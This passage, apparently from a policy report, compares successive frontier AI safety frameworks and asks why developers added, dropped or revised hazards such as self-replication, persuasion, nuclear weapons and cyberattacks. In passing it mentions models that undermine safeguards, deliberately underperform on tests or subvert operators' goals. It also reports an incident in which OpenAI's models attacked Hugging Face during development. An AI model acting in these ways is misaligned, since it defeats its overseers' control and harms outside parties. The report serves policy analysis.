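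OpenAI also added a category for AI self-improvement to its voluntary framework in April 2025. The table leaves this category out because the 2023 version already covered self-improvement under model autonomy.

### Hazards dropped or demoted

| Developer and date | Hazard | What happened | Outside credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomous replication | Became a checkpoint for further testing | General thanks, in the next version |
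| G42, before February 2025 | Autonomous operation in specialised fields | Postponed | METR and SaferAI |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Autonomy | Lost its separate threshold | Unnamed experts, for the whole version |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion | Removed | General thanks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to a research list | General thanks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Autonomy, including self-replication | Moved to a research list | General thanks |
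| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Removed from the list for investigation | None |
| Naver, July 2026 | Loss of control | Removed | Unnamed outsiders, for the whole version |

The treatment of self-replication suggests that governments did not shape these lists. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, named models that copy themselves without permission as part of a severe risk. Within a year, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each removed or demoted their self-replication threshold.

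Anthropic explained that it had first chosen the threshold "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that replication at that level did not call for stronger safeguards. It kept testing for related abilities. By March 2025, its checkpoint was a model that could independently do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Reaching that checkpoint would lead to more tests, including for other risks.

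OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion by other means: the document that describes how its models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A year later it argued that monitoring models after release often protects better than testing them beforehand.

This argument has some merit, since an influence operation may depend more on fake accounts and targeting than on how persuasive a model is in laboratory tests. But monitoring can only find an operation once it has begun. OpenAI could have put persuasion on its research list, alongside several other hazards that lacked mature tests, and kept testing it. Mowshowitz criticised the company for leaving persuasion off that list too.

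Anthropic's removal of nuclear weapons is harder to explain. Until 2026 its thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table in version 3.4 lists only chemical and biological weapons, and neither the policy nor its change log gives a reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, identifies two main justifications for the February rewrite: one developer can't control the risk from all the others, and the old policy created perverse incentives. Both are reasons to change what Anthropic promises to do about a dangerous model, but neither explains why it removed nuclear weapons from the dangers it covers.

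The most likely explanation for the removal is that Anthropic divided its material between documents. It wants the policy to focus on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and deals with additional legal requirements elsewhere. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with nuclear and radiological weapons, so Anthropic still has to address them in its compliance framework for the state. If so, the removal means that Anthropic gives nuclear weapons lower priority, not that it has decided to ignore them. Anthropic could settle the question in its Risk Reports, where it promises to give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess.

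The same rewrite dropped cyberattacks from the policy. Reviewing Anthropic's August assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called it odd "even now" to leave them out of the core threats. He understood the argument that a cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thought the company still had to deal with the risk in practice.

### Thresholds revised

| Developer and date | Change | Outside credit |
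|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes | General thanks |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two | General thanks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks lowered | General thanks |
| xAI, August 2025 | First actual limits | SecureBio, for the biology and chemistry test |
| xAI, December 2025 | Definition of catastrophe matched to Californian law | None |
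| Anthropic, February 2026 | State-programme threshold replaced by one for new weapons | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Entry-level researcher threshold removed | None |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified | Unnamed "readers" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels added | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | Highest threshold widened to models that could "substantially contribute" | None |
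| Anthropic, May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons revised | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | Numeric limits removed | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again | None |

The frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic are not in these tables because they appear to have changed little up to the end of 2025.

Several of these revisions were large. In 2025, a model reached Anthropic's lower AI research threshold if it could do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is the probable cause. A model could therefore do the work of hundreds of junior staff without reaching the new threshold. Anthropic accepts that it "may be sensible" to add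 an earlier threshold, and its sabotage threshold may apply to some such models first. An adviser could still have made a strong case for keeping the old threshold, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it asked anyone.

Outsiders criticised some revisions after they were made. Mowshowitz objected that the May threshold for new biological weapons had become too narrow, because it covered only models that substitute for scarce human experts. For example, a model that made each laboratory experiment ten times cheaper could let a team succeed by trial and error without a leading specialist. The threshold would not cover that model, because it would make the weapon easier to build without replacing the specialist's knowledge. If Anthropic changes the threshold in response, it will have taken outside input, but only for a later version.

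### The tally

| Type of change | Total | Outsider credited with the change or part of it | General credit only | No outsider credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard added | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Hazard dropped or demoted | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Threshold revised | 13 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All changes | 29 | 3 | 15 | 11 |

"General credit" includes thanks for a whole version, a list of sources, and a description of how the developer usually takes advice. The totals depend on how changes are grouped. For example, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite accounts for five entries but could be counted as one. With any grouping, the first row would still contain no addition that a developer attributed to a particular outsider.

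Even the changes credited to outside input show little outside influence on thresholds, because xAI chose its own limit and Anthropic's readers may have been its own staff.

Outside input therefore had a slightly more visible effect on thresholds than on additions to hazard lists, but both effects were small. In the clearest example, outside input led G42 to shorten its hazard list.

### How much the law explains

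The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four.

Other passages follow California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI uses the law's figures for deaths and financial losses, as xAI had done. It also uses the law's wording when it defines loss of control partly as conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

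The strongest evidence that the law led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation comes from comparing the two frameworks the company had in force in May 2026. The one written to satisfy regulators included the hazard, but the voluntary Preparedness Framework still left it out, 13 months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from it. If new research or advice had convinced OpenAI that manipulation deserved the same treatment as cyberattacks, it could have added the hazard to both.

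The law explains less of OpenAI's decision on loss of control. A year earlier, before it had to report on the subject, the company had already put related dangers on its research list, including models that undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly on tests. The legal deadline may therefore have affected the timing and wording more than the choice itself.

Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the code appeared, and gave it the same name that the code uses. The company said the addition built on its own research into how AI can manipulate people. The code may also have prompted it, since a company may have research ready and publish a threshold when the law gives it a reason to. A draft from before the code would help show whether this happened, but Google DeepMind has not published one.

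Anthropic's sabotage threshold also came after the code, but the law probably didn't prompt it. A developer copying the code's list into its policy would have added manipulation and kept cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Anthropic left out manipulation and dropped the other two. It also wrote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as any law defines it. Its own research is the more likely source, because in March 2025 it had already named the danger of models subverting their operators' goals.

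The three earliest additions can't have been responses to the code or Senate Bill 53. Anthropic added AI research before either existed, and Google DeepMind made its two additions in February 2025, before either was final.

Outside experts influenced hazard lists through the law. Independent experts drafted the EU code, with comments from companies, civil society and others, and so helped put manipulation on OpenAI's list without having to persuade OpenAI that it belonged there. This may be a more reliable route than private advice, because a developer can turn down an adviser but needs a better reason to ignore a regulator. However, the trusted-actors clause calls for input on thresholds, and OpenAI added manipulation without setting any thresholds for it.

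Legal requirements can also shorten a voluntary policy, because a developer with a separate compliance document can drop a hazard from its main framework and still meet its obligations. A reader of only Anthropic's policy would conclude that the company had stopped considering nuclear weapons, and a reader of only OpenAI's legal framework might think that OpenAI gave manipulation the same standing as cyberattacks.

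### Copying other developers

Google DeepMind tracked the automation of AI research five months before Anthropic did, and Anthropic and OpenAI covered nuclear and chemical weapons before Google DeepMind did. Developers read each other's frameworks and meet in the Frontier Model Forum, so they may well have copied some of these additions from one another. But the order of publication can't prove copying, because companies that study similar models may reach the same conclusion independently.

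Copying also fails to explain the changes on manipulation, where two companies moved in opposite directions. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added its own version five months later.

In the one documented case of influence between developers, OpenAI used criteria that drew partly on Meta's framework to justify dropping persuasion as a hazard. If several companies adopt similar criteria, they may all leave out the same hard-to-measure hazard.

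### Learning from research and accidents

When developers add hazards or adjust thresholds, they most often cite their own research as the reason. This is also the hardest explanation for outsiders to check, since a company that had taken private advice could describe the resulting change as its own idea. Stated reasons are more convincing when they include something awkward for the company, such as Anthropic's admission that it had chosen its replication threshold before it understood the threat well.

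Accidents can influence developers more than outside advice does. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describes what the company changed after its models attacked Hugging Face. Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools.

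OpenAI also decided that it needed a broader approach than the voluntary framework provided, including stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. The framework has no threshold for a model that acts without authorisation during development, so the rewrite could add one, and the reason would be an event inside the company.

People outside OpenAI may have contributed to its assessment of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that "expert assessments", along with internal tests, contributed to the company's conclusion that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities. Those experts judged a model against an existing threshold. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations in the new framework. If it asks them which dangers the old version missed, and reports their answers, it could become the first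 signatory to document outside input that added a hazard.

### Where developers did mention consultation

Outside consultation is a reasonably plausible explanation for Google DeepMind's February 2025 additions, because the unnamed experts the company credited had helped with the risks themselves as well as with tests and safeguards. If any of them argued for one of the additions, that would be a good example of outside input having an effect, but the company has not reported one.

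When developers consulted outsiders about a particular hazard, or planned to, the hazard usually ended up without a threshold. Anthropic was "actively consulting experts" about persuasion in March 2025 and has never set a threshold for it. It also planned to consult cyber specialists, but later removed cyberattacks from its policy. OpenAI promised to engage national security officials on nuclear weapons and still has no nuclear threshold. G42 worked with METR and SaferAI on its list of hazards and postponed covering autonomy.

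The companies may have followed sound expert advice that the science was too immature for a useful threshold. Or they may have mentioned consultation to have something to say about a hazard they weren't ready to act on. Only G42's case includes evidence that the advice affected the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI described consultation that was under way or planned, and neither has published the results.

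### What missing credit can and can't show

Developers have reasons not to name an adviser who changed their minds. Advice on nuclear weapons may be classified, a government scientist may not want publicity, and a contract may forbid either side from discussing the work. Commitment VII also exempts sensitive details from publication. An adviser may also have had a large effect by persuading a company not to remove a hazard from its framework, which comparing versions could not reveal.

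How much silence should count depends on how often a company would have given credit if the advice had mattered. Suppose, before looking at a framework, that there is a 50% chance that an outsider prompted a particular addition. If developers credit such advice half the time, and never give credit falsely, the chance after finding no credit is:

*(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33%*

If they credit it only one time in ten, because the subject is secret, the chance hardly changes:

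*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%*

The numbers are invented, but they show why readers can infer very little from silence about a classified weapons threshold. Readers can infer more from silence about manipulation or AI research, because much of the relevant work is public and companies have readily thanked outsiders in general terms, so they had little reason to hide a specific contribution.

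Better evidence would link what the advice said to what the developer changed. METR's work on Anthropic shows why timing alone is not enough. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the use of a survey on how people used the model, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

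In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research to address whether the threshold is met when AI speeds up research while other obstacles slow it down. There is little reason to credit METR with this change, since its criticism was about whether Anthropic had good evidence about its current models. If METR had recommended the new definition before Anthropic adopted it, a reader could reasonably infer influence even without a formal acknowledgement. An adviser can also supply evidence of its influence, as SaferAI did by disclosing its work for G42.

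### Hazards that nobody has listed

Others had already identified all seven of the hazards that the developers added, in some cases two years earlier. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023, and a day after the companies made their promises in Seoul, ministers described models that deceive people and escape oversight.

This is unsurprising given how developers look for hazards. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve frameworks and found that almost none described a process for discovering unknown hazards. Without one, a developer will mostly learn of new hazards from laws, other companies' frameworks or accidents. Outside advisers don't necessarily solve this problem, because an expert hired to improve a biology threshold will usually focus on biology.

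OpenAI is a partial exception. In its December 2023 framework, it planned to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Its 2026 legal framework relies more on reviews, held at least once a year, of changes in models' capabilities, new laws and incidents across the industry. Such reviews can identify a hazard after it has caused trouble somewhere, but they are less suited to finding one beforehand.

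In 2025 Anthropic committed to re-examining all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards, but Version 3.4 no longer includes that commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does address gaps in its thinking about misalignment. One of the eight claims in the report's argument is that Anthropic's threat modelling is "sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

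Outsiders are well placed to test that claim, since the people who wrote a list are less likely to notice what is missing from it. A developer could give several groups access to a model and ask each to look for a route to severe harm that the developer's framework doesn't cover. It could then publish both the suggestions it accepted and those it rejected, leaving out dangerous details.
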